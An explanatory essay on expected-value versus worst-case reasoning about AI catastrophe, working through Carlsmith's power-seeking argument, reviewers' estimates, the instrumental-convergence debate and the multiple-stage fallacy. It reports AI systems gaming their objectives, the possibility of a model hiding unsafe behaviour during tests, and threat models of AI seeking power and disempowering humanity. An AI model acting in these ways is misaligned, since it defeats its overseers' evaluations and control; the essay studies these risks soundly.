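# Worst-case and expected-value reasoning about catastrophic risk from advanced AI

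## What expected-value and worst-case reasoning are

Expected-value reasoning and worst-case reasoning are two ways of deciding what to do about a danger that may never occur. A person who reasons by expected value multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. A person who reasons from the worst case picks the option that does best if the worst plausible case is true. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and the danger is likely, both methods lead to taking the precaution. They can lead to different choices when a danger is very improbable and very large, as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI may be.

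*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, must put limits on worst-case outcomes, whereas mainstream AI evaluation reports average performance. In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik argues that assuming the worst leads to bad decisions about new technology in general, and that using rough probabilities leads to better ones.

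### Probability as degree of belief

In this setting, a probability is a degree of belief, which philosophers also call a credence. It is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone expects something to be true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it, and that number can be read as a price. Someone with a credence of 0.8 can accept paying up to $80 for a ticket that pays $100 if the thing proves true. At 1% the ticket is worth $1, and at 0.05% it is worth five cents. These prices also explain why credences in a claim and its negation have to sum to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain would pay $75 for one ticket and $30 for the other, then collect $100 whatever the weather, losing $5.

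The word "probability" can also refer to a fact about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* illustrates the difference between the two senses with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. One answer is that the chance of heads is ½, because the evidence favours neither side. Another is that the chance is either 0 or 1, depending on the coin. Glimpsing a head on one face changes the first answer to 1 but does not change the second.

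An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as 0.05%, describes what the evidence supports so far. The facts that would determine whether one happens, such as how hard it is to control a system more capable than its makers, may already be fixed, but new evidence about them can change the estimate a lot.

### Known odds and uncertain odds

A fair coin also has a ½ chance of heads, but its odds are known and no further study will change them, whereas the trick coin's odds are themselves in doubt. If each coin is tossed twice, the chance of two heads is ¼ with the fair coin and still ½ with the trick one.

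Decision theorists call a choice with known probabilities a decision "under risk", and a choice with unknown or partly known probabilities a decision "under uncertainty". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, notes that the only clear cases of known probabilities are textbook ones, with dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Anywhere else, treating a probability as known is a simplification, though it can be a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of the failure rate of a technical component with a long and well-documented record, and contrasts it with experts' estimates for a new type of component. When a probability is uncertain, an analyst can give a range instead of a single number, such as "between 0.1 and 0.4". Hansson argues that an exact number from an expert does not remove the uncertainty, because experts have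 been wrong before and a rational listener allows for the possibility that they are wrong again.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is very uncertain because none has ever happened, so there are no past frequencies to estimate it from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, contrasts AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. They can't do this for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings. The paper finds that researchers have become better at describing catastrophe scenarios but still have few methods for estimating their probabilities. An assessor may therefore end up with both a best estimate and a higher figure that the evidence does not rule out.

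### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of all its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For three outcomes with values v₁, v₂ and v₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, that is

p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃.

If the values are numbers of deaths, the sum is the expected number of deaths. A 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that kills 2,000 people comes to two expected deaths, even though the actual toll would be either zero or 2,000. This measure entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of nuclear reactors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the standard technical meaning of "risk" in many disciplines today. The corresponding rule for choices is expected utility theory, in which "utility" is a number for how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*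 (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which means choosing effective means to one's ends.

Critics object that expected-value reasoning forbids a common kind of caution. Suppose one policy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing fifty. The expected deaths are 0.001 for the first and 0.0005 for the second. If every death counts the same, expected-value reasoning requires choosing the second policy. Many people would rather accept the higher chance of a single death to avoid the risk of fifty, and it is hard to call them confused. They know the probabilities, so better evidence would not change their minds.

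### Worst-case reasoning

Worst-case reasoning means choosing the option that would do best if the worst plausible case were true. The worst plausible case is the worst outcome, or the highest probability of catastrophe, that the evidence does not rule out. Without the limit to plausible cases, one could always imagine something worse.

British emergency planners use nearly the same idea. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines a reasonable worst-case scenario as the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic, the planners assume that half the population falls ill, though they don't predict this and accept that the real share could be higher or lower. Careful people can disagree about which scenarios are plausible and which are highly unlikely, because the 
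distinction is a matter of judgement.

The expected-value definition of risk comes from nuclear safety, which is also a standard example of worst-case planning. Nuclear regulators require several layers of protection and continuous checks on the assumptions behind a safety case. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends the same approach for AI, with the added reason that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so passing is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a pump or a valve.

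Tomasik argues against assuming the worst with a hypothetical example of two new pesticides, each tested in a single preliminary study. The results suggest a 0.9 chance that pesticide A causes cancer and a 0.4 chance that B does. A regulator who assumes the worst until someone proves otherwise treats both as certain carcinogens and spends as much on controlling B as on controlling A. This is a strong objection to treating every unproved harm as certain. It is a weaker objection to planning for the top of a range supported by evidence, though that approach also discards information about where in the range the truth probably lies.

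### Existential catastrophe

In debates about AI, the worst outcome is usually called an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with introducing the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. The essay also quotes Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

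In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds that defining existential catastrophe as extinction is simpler but both too broad and too narrow. The definition is too broad because humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so only early extinction should count. It is also too narrow, since some disasters with survivors look about as bad as extinction. Greaves's examples include a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and a world dictatorship that never ends.

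### A one-year delay

The numbers in the following example are invented. They make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of anything.

Suppose the world could delay its most advanced AI by one year. The delay would lead to 1 million deaths, because medical advances would come later. It would also reduce by one tenth the risk of a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how large that risk is without it. The best estimate is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000, and the worst plausible estimate is 1%.

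| | Best estimate | Worst plausible estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe without delay | 0.05% | 1% |
| Probability of catastrophe with delay | 0.045% | 0.9% |
| Expected lives that delay saves | 400,000 | 8 million |
| Lives that delay costs | 1 million | 1 million |
| Net effect of delay | 600,000 lives lost | 7 million lives saved |

At the best estimate, the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 percentage points. With 8 billion lives at stake, that saves 400,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the million lost because of the delay, so a person who reasons by expected value chooses not to delay. At the worst plausible estimate, the reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8 million lives in expectation, so a person who plans for the worst case chooses to delay.

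Both people do the same multiplication and differ only in the probability they use. Looking at the worst outcome alone would not help them choose, because the delay leaves nine tenths of the risk in place and everyone might die under either option. The worst plausible case in this example is therefore the highest plausible probability of that outcome.

A similar dispute exists over when to build superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the present toll of disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. The invented cost of a year's delay, 1 million preventable deaths, is less than one-sixtieth of that annual toll. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation. A more skilful surgeon may become available later, but the patient may die while waiting. His models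 count only the interests of people now alive, and in most of them the best delay is a few years at most, unless the starting risk is very high and safety work is slow. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about the delay may disagree about how likely the catastrophe is, how bad it would be, or which rule to use to decide, given those two estimates.

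Evidence bears on how likely a catastrophe is, but how bad it would be depends partly on values. The example counts only 8 billion deaths, while someone who also counts the future people who would never exist will see a far larger loss, even at the same probability. Philosophers disagree on this, and Greaves notes that some theories may not treat early extinction as enormously bad. Two assessors might accept 0.05% as the best estimate of the probability, 1% as the top of the plausible range and 8 billion deaths as the harm, and still recommend opposite policies because they use different decision rules.

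The British risk register scores likelihood and impact separately. Likelihood has five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%, and impact ranges from minor to catastrophic. In the 2026 edition, the government raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to the top of the scale after further analysis pointed to much worse effects on essential services. A planner could accept this change in the event's severity without thinking the event more likely.

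These questions are easy to confuse in ordinary argument, especially the first and the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, a matter of belief, from cautiousness, a matter of choice. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the most plausible assignment does. A cautious person may hold ordinary beliefs and still avoid the worst outcomes, even if that lowers expected value. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* reports a similar distinction from Mary Phuong, who separates when to believe that things will go badly from when to concentrate effort on the worlds where they do.

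Mixing expected-value and worst-case reasoning can count the same caution twice. Suppose an assessor thinks the probability of a catastrophe is 0.05%, but reports 1% to be safe. A colleague may take 1% as the best estimate, look for a worst plausible case above it, and plan for 5% or 10%, though nobody has evidence for those numbers.

A full assessment of the delay takes the questions in roughly this order:

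1. The assessor breaks the catastrophe into the conditions that must all hold for it to happen, and multiplies their probabilities.
2. A check follows on whether the multiplication has produced too low a figure.
3. The assessor asks whether it is catastrophe that needs the long list of conditions, or survival.
4. The estimate then has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong.
5. With a probability in hand, the assessor weighs the lives that delay saves against the lives it costs, and finds the break-even probability at which they match.
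6. In some cases expected value itself favours planning for the worst, and the assessor looks for those before treating the two approaches as rivals.
7. If the probability still will not settle on one figure, the assessor needs a rule that can do without one, such as maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.
8. There also has to be some view on how small a probability may still settle the choice, since a large enough harm could otherwise outweigh everything else.
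9. The practice of AI developers and governments shows how institutions act on risks they cannot rule out.
10. Last comes a judgement on which answers the evidence supports, and on what would settle the rest.

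## Breaking a catastrophe scenario into conditions and multiplying

Most detailed scenarios for an AI catastrophe require several conditions to hold. Someone has to build a capable enough system, the system has to act against its makers' wishes, and people have to fail to stop it. Such a list is called a conjunctive chain. To estimate the probability of the whole scenario, an assessor estimates the probability of each condition in turn and multiplies the results.

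### The multiplication rule

For two conditions, A and B, the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability that B is true if A is true. If there is a third condition, C, the assessor also multiplies by the probability of C given both A and B, and so on for each further condition.

Leaving out the "given A" can produce a badly wrong answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company releases an unsafe AI system, and a 50% chance that regulators are too weak to contain the damage. Multiplying those figures gives 25%. But weak regulators make an unsafe release more likely, so a release would be evidence that the regulators are weak. If the probability that they are weak rises to 80% given a release, the right answer is 50% × 80%, or 40%. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, the rule works even when the conditions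 are not independent, as long as each estimate takes the earlier conditions as true.

Adding a condition lowers the product unless that condition is certain to hold, because no probability is greater than 1. The product falls quickly even when every condition is likely. Six conditions at 90% each give 53%, and ten give 35%. Six conditions at 50% each give 1.6%.

Small differences between assessors grow in the same way. Suppose the catastrophe in the one-year delay example required six equally likely conditions. A probability of 28% for each would give about 0.05%, the best estimate in that example, while 46% for each would give about 1%, the worst plausible estimate. Two assessors could therefore differ by only 18 percentage points on each condition and reach estimates twenty times apart, on opposite sides of the decision.

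### Carlsmith's argument

An influential use of the method is Carlsmith's (2021) report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* The worry is that an AI system with the wrong objectives would try to gain power over people, because power helps with almost any objective. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review this in *Artificial Intelligence* as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

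Carlsmith asks how likely AI systems with three properties are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of how gaining and keeping power would affect those plans.

| Condition | In plain words | Probability if the earlier conditions hold | Running product |
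|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Harmful power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
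| Disempowerment | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith leaves a 20% chance that incentives are weak, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might be able to do the same work. He puts the probability that alignment is difficult at only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and because regulation and liability give companies reasons not to release a system they don't trust. But a system might hide its objectives, or a company might release it anyway to keep up with competitors.

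He expects smaller incidents to come before any trillion-dollar one (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina), so harmful power-seeking on that scale would mean that people had failed to respond to the warnings. But everyone permanently losing power would be far worse still, and the world might react forcefully before then, so he puts the chance that such harm leads to disempowerment at 40%.

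Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high estimates for the conditions, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

He also describes the product as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI before 2070. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as those in which the wrong people gain power through AI.

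*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that the total probability of an existential outcome is the probability of reaching it through the specified scenario plus the probability of reaching it in any other way. An analyst who leaves out the second part assumes it is zero. However, the product is a lower bound on the total only if the estimates in it are right. If Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty is much too high, for example, the true total could be well below 5%.

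In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he puts the probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy humanity's future in the "double-digit" range. That statement has no end date and does not refer to the six conditions, so it is not a direct update of his earlier 5% estimate.

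### What events have settled

The figures above are from 2021 and 2022, and events up to December 2026 have largely settled two of the conditions, feasibility and incentives. The strongest AI models now outperform the best humans at some kinds of research and can carry out long tasks on their own. The less certain part of the feasibility condition is how well they understand what power could do for them. There is little doubt about incentives, since companies are spending enormous sums to build AI agents and customers are paying to use them.

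Treating both conditions as certain, and keeping Carlsmith's other four figures, raises the product from 5.1% to 9.9%. The figure for alignment difficulty should arguably be higher too. He chose 40% partly because fifty years is a long time to make progress on the problem, but capable systems arrived much sooner.

The other conditions are still unsettled. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence of specification gaming, in which an AI system meets the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to go round in circles hitting targets instead of finishing the race. But Hadshar found no public example, as of October 2023, of an AI system seeking power because of misaligned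 goals, and concluded that the evidence was concerning but inconclusive.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review Carlsmith's report, and later put nearly the same questions to 21 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Twelve of the invited reviewers allowed their estimates to be published. In the table, a dash means the reviewer gave no separate figure.

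| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Harmful power-seeking | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | <0.001% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
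| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
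| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | >77% |

Soares, who works on AI alignment, used a shorter version of the argument, which Carlsmith gives in an appendix. Its three conditions are feasibility, alignment difficulty, and a final condition covering everything from deployment to existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%, and adds that even this seems a bit too low. He thinks most of the remaining chance of survival comes from the possibility that dangerous systems will take longer to arrive than he expects. Soares and Lifland also object to the framing, because survival, rather than catastrophe, may be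 the outcome that needs a long list of conditions.

Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, is the only reviewer whose overall estimate is far from the product of the probabilities he assigned to the conditions. The product is 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He worried that multiplying many stages produces too low a number, and he also argued for giving at least some weight to pessimists' views.

The widest gaps are over alignment difficulty, where Kokotajlo's figure is 750 times Thorstad's, and disempowerment, where it is 190 times Thorstad's. Incentives and harmful power-seeking together add a factor of about 14, so Kokotajlo's product is about two million times Thorstad's. Kokotajlo and Thorstad nearly agree about feasibility, and both give 98% for catastrophe. The anonymous computer scientist's very low total also depends on the last two conditions, though that reviewer may have misread the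 final one.

Feasibility matters more among the other reviewers. Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel all gave it a probability of 30% or less, which is partly why their overall estimates were low.

Some people who worked through the argument separately reached estimates close to Carlsmith's. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, writes in the Alignment Newsletter that he filled in his own figures before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%. He then decided that one of his figures was too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but considered the difference tiny compared with the overall uncertainty.

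### Would AI systems seek that much power?

The philosopher Thorstad wanted a stronger argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that very different agents would pursue certain means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. The conditions of alignment difficulty and harmful power-seeking both depend on this idea. If power is useful for nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that gives a system no reason to seek power, and a system with the wrong goals will probably seek it. If the idea is wrong, the probabilities of both conditions fall.

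In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than its defenders have established. Even if power would help most agents achieve their goals, it does not follow that most agents would pursue it, let alone far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He gives the example that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

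One common argument for the stronger claim is that developers will fail to give AI systems the right goals. Thorstad replies that a system with slightly wrong goals would be misaligned but would not take over the world. His example is a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The danger, he argues, comes from a system that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or that values something else so much that disempowerment hardly counts. Known failures are much milder, and many involve very simple systems. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests.

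Thorstad also argues that language models understand human instructions too well to make the crude errors in older thought experiments. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It said no, and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes one, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with a real opportunity to gain power. GPT-4o is also well behind the strongest models of 2026, and Thorstad himself describes it as far from the best.

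Other researchers have tried to prove that AI agents will seek power. In a 2021 paper, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied agents that move between states and receive a reward in each one. They proved that, for most ways of assigning the rewards, it is better to keep more future states within reach. An agent that has shut down can reach only one state, so avoiding shutdown is better under most assignments.

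Thorstad tests this reasoning by imagining Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave once it enters. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Developers could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike, which suggests that counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. Training also makes some goals much more likely than others. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady at a crossing, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across.

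The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), though it addresses a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper. Tarsney, also a philosopher and one of the twelve reviewers, defines an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, where a result can be a gamble between several outcomes. He then considers an agent whose goals are unknown to us. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, the agent is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second.

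Tarsney accepts that few real choices are so simple, since most options open some possibilities and close others. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will want the power to prevent the few bad ones, while an agent that dislikes most outcomes will want the power to make the few good ones more likely. When these two kinds of power conflict, nobody can predict which an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

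But this problem mostly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever the agent values, no position has a higher expected value for it than absolute power, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. The argument is therefore most convincing for a system with a real chance of taking over, the kind that matters most here. It is much less convincing in a world where many powerful parties keep one another in check, or for a system that can already expect to get most of what it wants. Tarsney adds that a 50% chance of power-seeking by the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

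This reply answers part of the objection. Tarsney assumes we know nothing about the agent's goals, whereas Thorstad thinks we can infer a lot about them from its training. An agent that wants humans to remain in charge would lose something it values by taking over, so a takeover would not give it absolute power in Tarsney's sense. The main disagreement is then about how reliably training produces agents that care enough about this, and neither the theorems nor the bank robbery example can settle it. Tarsney is unsure whether alignment will be hard.

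Thorstad's argument also supports his own 0.1% for alignment difficulty less than it may seem to. He argues that existing defences of a claim fail, but the claim could still be true. Someone could accept every step of his argument and still give the condition 10%, which would lower Carlsmith's original 5.1% to about 1.3%. Justifying 0.1% requires some positive reason to be confident that alignment will be easy.

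### What the method is good for

The clearest benefit of breaking the argument into conditions is that people can see where they disagree. Wallace and the anonymous software engineer both gave an overall estimate of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace doubted that the systems would exist by 2070 but expected serious trouble if they did. The engineer thought the systems very likely to exist by then, but expected early incidents to prompt a correction before great harm occurred.

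The same news should therefore change their estimates by very different amounts. If both take feasibility as certain and change nothing else, Wallace's total rises tenfold and the engineer's by about a tenth. If Wallace also takes incentives as certain, his remaining figures multiply to 21%, although he gave no figure for whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His low estimate was mainly a forecast about timing, and that forecast is now out of date. The same change raises Garfinkel's total only from 0.4% to 1.7%, because he also thought alignment would probably not be very difficult.

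Writing out the conditions can also reveal some that a short description leaves out. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) divides the scenario "AI rapidly becomes more intelligent and causes a catastrophe" into six conditions and separates a system's intelligence from its knowledge and its control over the world. One condition is that the system turns knowledge into enough control to cause a catastrophe, which might happen within minutes or take years. The distinction matters for policy because a government that cannot limit how intelligent a system becomes may still be able to limit what it knows or controls.

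The right number of conditions is partly a matter of judgement. Nanda wanted Carlsmith to treat the world's response to early warning incidents as a separate condition, since so much depends on it. Carlsmith thinks that dividing the argument further might well be valuable, and warns that an argument with very few conditions can obscure how much must be true for its conclusion to hold. But each extra condition is another probability that an assessor may set too low. Yudkowsky calls the resulting error the multiple-stage fallacy, and both Kokotajlo and Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate suffered from it.

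## Checking whether the multiplied figure is too low

The multiple-stage fallacy is a way of reaching a falsely low probability for almost any outcome by listing the stages it has to go through, giving each one a middling probability, and multiplying. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, named the error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* and advised against this style of reasoning altogether. His main example is an American election.

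### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, editor of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's article *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to survive: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%.

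By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's method then implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prices on prediction markets, where people bet on events, implied a chance of about 75%. Trump went on to win the nomination.

His victory does not by itself refute the 2%, since things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver made a similar point in his post-mortem but still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident. He thought most of the problem might be that they were educated guesses made without a statistical model. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees about the lack of a model and discusses a suggestion that the starting figure should have been 10–12%. With six equal stages, that figure requires a chance of about 70% at each stage instead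 of 50%.

The gap between 25% and 75% is better evidence of a mistake, because the method gave a figure for a situation that later arose. The comparison is still a little unfair to Silver, because his figure covered both narrow and easy passage through the four stages, and by March the bettors could see which had happened.

### Failing to update on the earlier stages

A forecaster who knows that each probability must take the earlier stages as given can still set it too low, because it is hard to imagine being surprised four times and revise one's beliefs as much as four real surprises would require. Morris (2016) recalls that Silver's team had compared Trump with Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, earlier candidates whose campaigns failed. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver still pictured Trump as a weak candidate when imagining him fighting for delegates in the spring. But a candidate who had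 got that far would probably not have been weak.

For example, suppose a jar holds 100 jelly beans, all the same colour, and the colour is equally likely to be any of ten. The chance that all the beans are red is 10%, because if the first bean is red, the other 99 must be too. Someone who multiplied 10% by itself a hundred times, once for each bean, would wrongly conclude that an all-red jar is practically impossible.

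Most real chains fall somewhere between the jar and a series of coin tosses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage was then 50%, as Silver estimated, and his chance of passing all six was 8%. Each pass made it more likely that he was a strong candidate, so after four passes his chance of passing the last two was 68%, not far from the market's figure.

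Errors in the stage estimates can also be correlated, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that estimates built by multiplication are especially sensitive to this. Mistakes partly cancel when a forecaster is too high on some stages and too low on others, but if the same mistaken belief makes all six estimates a fifth too low, the product is only about a quarter of what it should be.

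Dependence can also push the true figure down. Suppose AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. That is evidence of weak institutions, which makes permanent human disempowerment more likely, so an assessor who ignores this effect will get too low a figure. But the damage would also frighten governments into acting, which makes disempowerment less likely, and ignoring that will make the figure too high.

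### Avoiding extreme probabilities

People tend to keep their estimates away from 0 and 100%, so multiplying a long chain of them gives a very low product. The market's 75% for Trump's last two stages implied something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, which would have sounded rash before the event. Yudkowsky thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are particularly prone to this mistake, because they have learned to distrust an estimate of 90% even when it is right.

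*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, gives an extreme example. Suppose the correct probability of a claim is 90%, and someone who wants it to look unlikely splits it into 24 parts that must all be true. If a listener gives each part a seemingly generous 95%, multiplying them yields 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to give each part about 99.6%, which few people would dare to do.

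A sceptic also has a reason to keep adding stages. An assessor can test for this by checking that splitting a stage in two leaves the product unchanged. If a condition has a probability of 50%, its two halves must multiply to 50%, so if they are equal, each must be about 71%. An assessor who gives each half 50% has halved the total without any new evidence.

### Treating optional stages as required

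Trump had won enough delegates to secure the nomination by the end of Silver's fifth stage, so he never faced the sixth, a fight at the convention. The right figure for the sixth stage was the probability that he would either avoid a fight or win one.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. A chain might include the condition that a company releases a dangerous system, although thieves could also steal a system that the company had withheld. Suppose the company has a 50% chance of releasing the system. If it does, there is a 2% chance of catastrophe, and if it doesn't, there is a 1% chance of catastrophe through theft. The chain counts only the first case and gives 1%, but theft adds 0.5%, so the full risk is 1.5%. The error may be small if the chain's conditions are broad enough to leave few other routes to catastrophe.

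### How strong is the evidence of a bias?

The multiplication itself is valid. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes in a comment on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is false. He thinks Yudkowsky has found real mistakes, but that readers often remember the fallacy's name and forget what the mistakes were.

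The most detailed defence comes from Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky criticised most harshly. Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him, and Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that every probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier steps going well. He had looked for other routes to revival and found none with more than a tiny chance. He was also not a motivated sceptic, since he had set a threshold in advance and would have signed up for cryonics if the estimate had passed it.

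Kaufman accepts part of the criticism. His first version had so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he later cut them. He also agrees that it is very hard to imagine a run of surprising successes and absorb what they would mean, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

He argues more broadly that two bad examples cannot show that a method usually fails. Businesses routinely predict what share of website visitors will buy something by multiplying the rates at each stage, and he says this works much better than guessing the final share directly. A reader of Yudkowsky's post recalls that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method constantly.

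There is little formal evidence on either side. The checklist in *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016) says that breaking problems into parts reduces error by 35%, but that figure covers forecasting in general, and many of those problems don't resemble a chain of probabilities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looks for research on whether multiplying stages beats a direct estimate, and finds little. The same review also appeared as *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, where a reader offers sport as a counterexample, arguing that the only sensible way to forecast a World Cup is match by match.

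An online shop can measure how many visitors reach each page, and a football bookmaker has thousands of past matches to learn from, so both soon find out if their estimates for a stage are too low. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't check their estimates this way because it has never happened. The method's success with websites and football is therefore good evidence that the arithmetic works, but much weaker evidence that people can estimate the stages of an unprecedented event.

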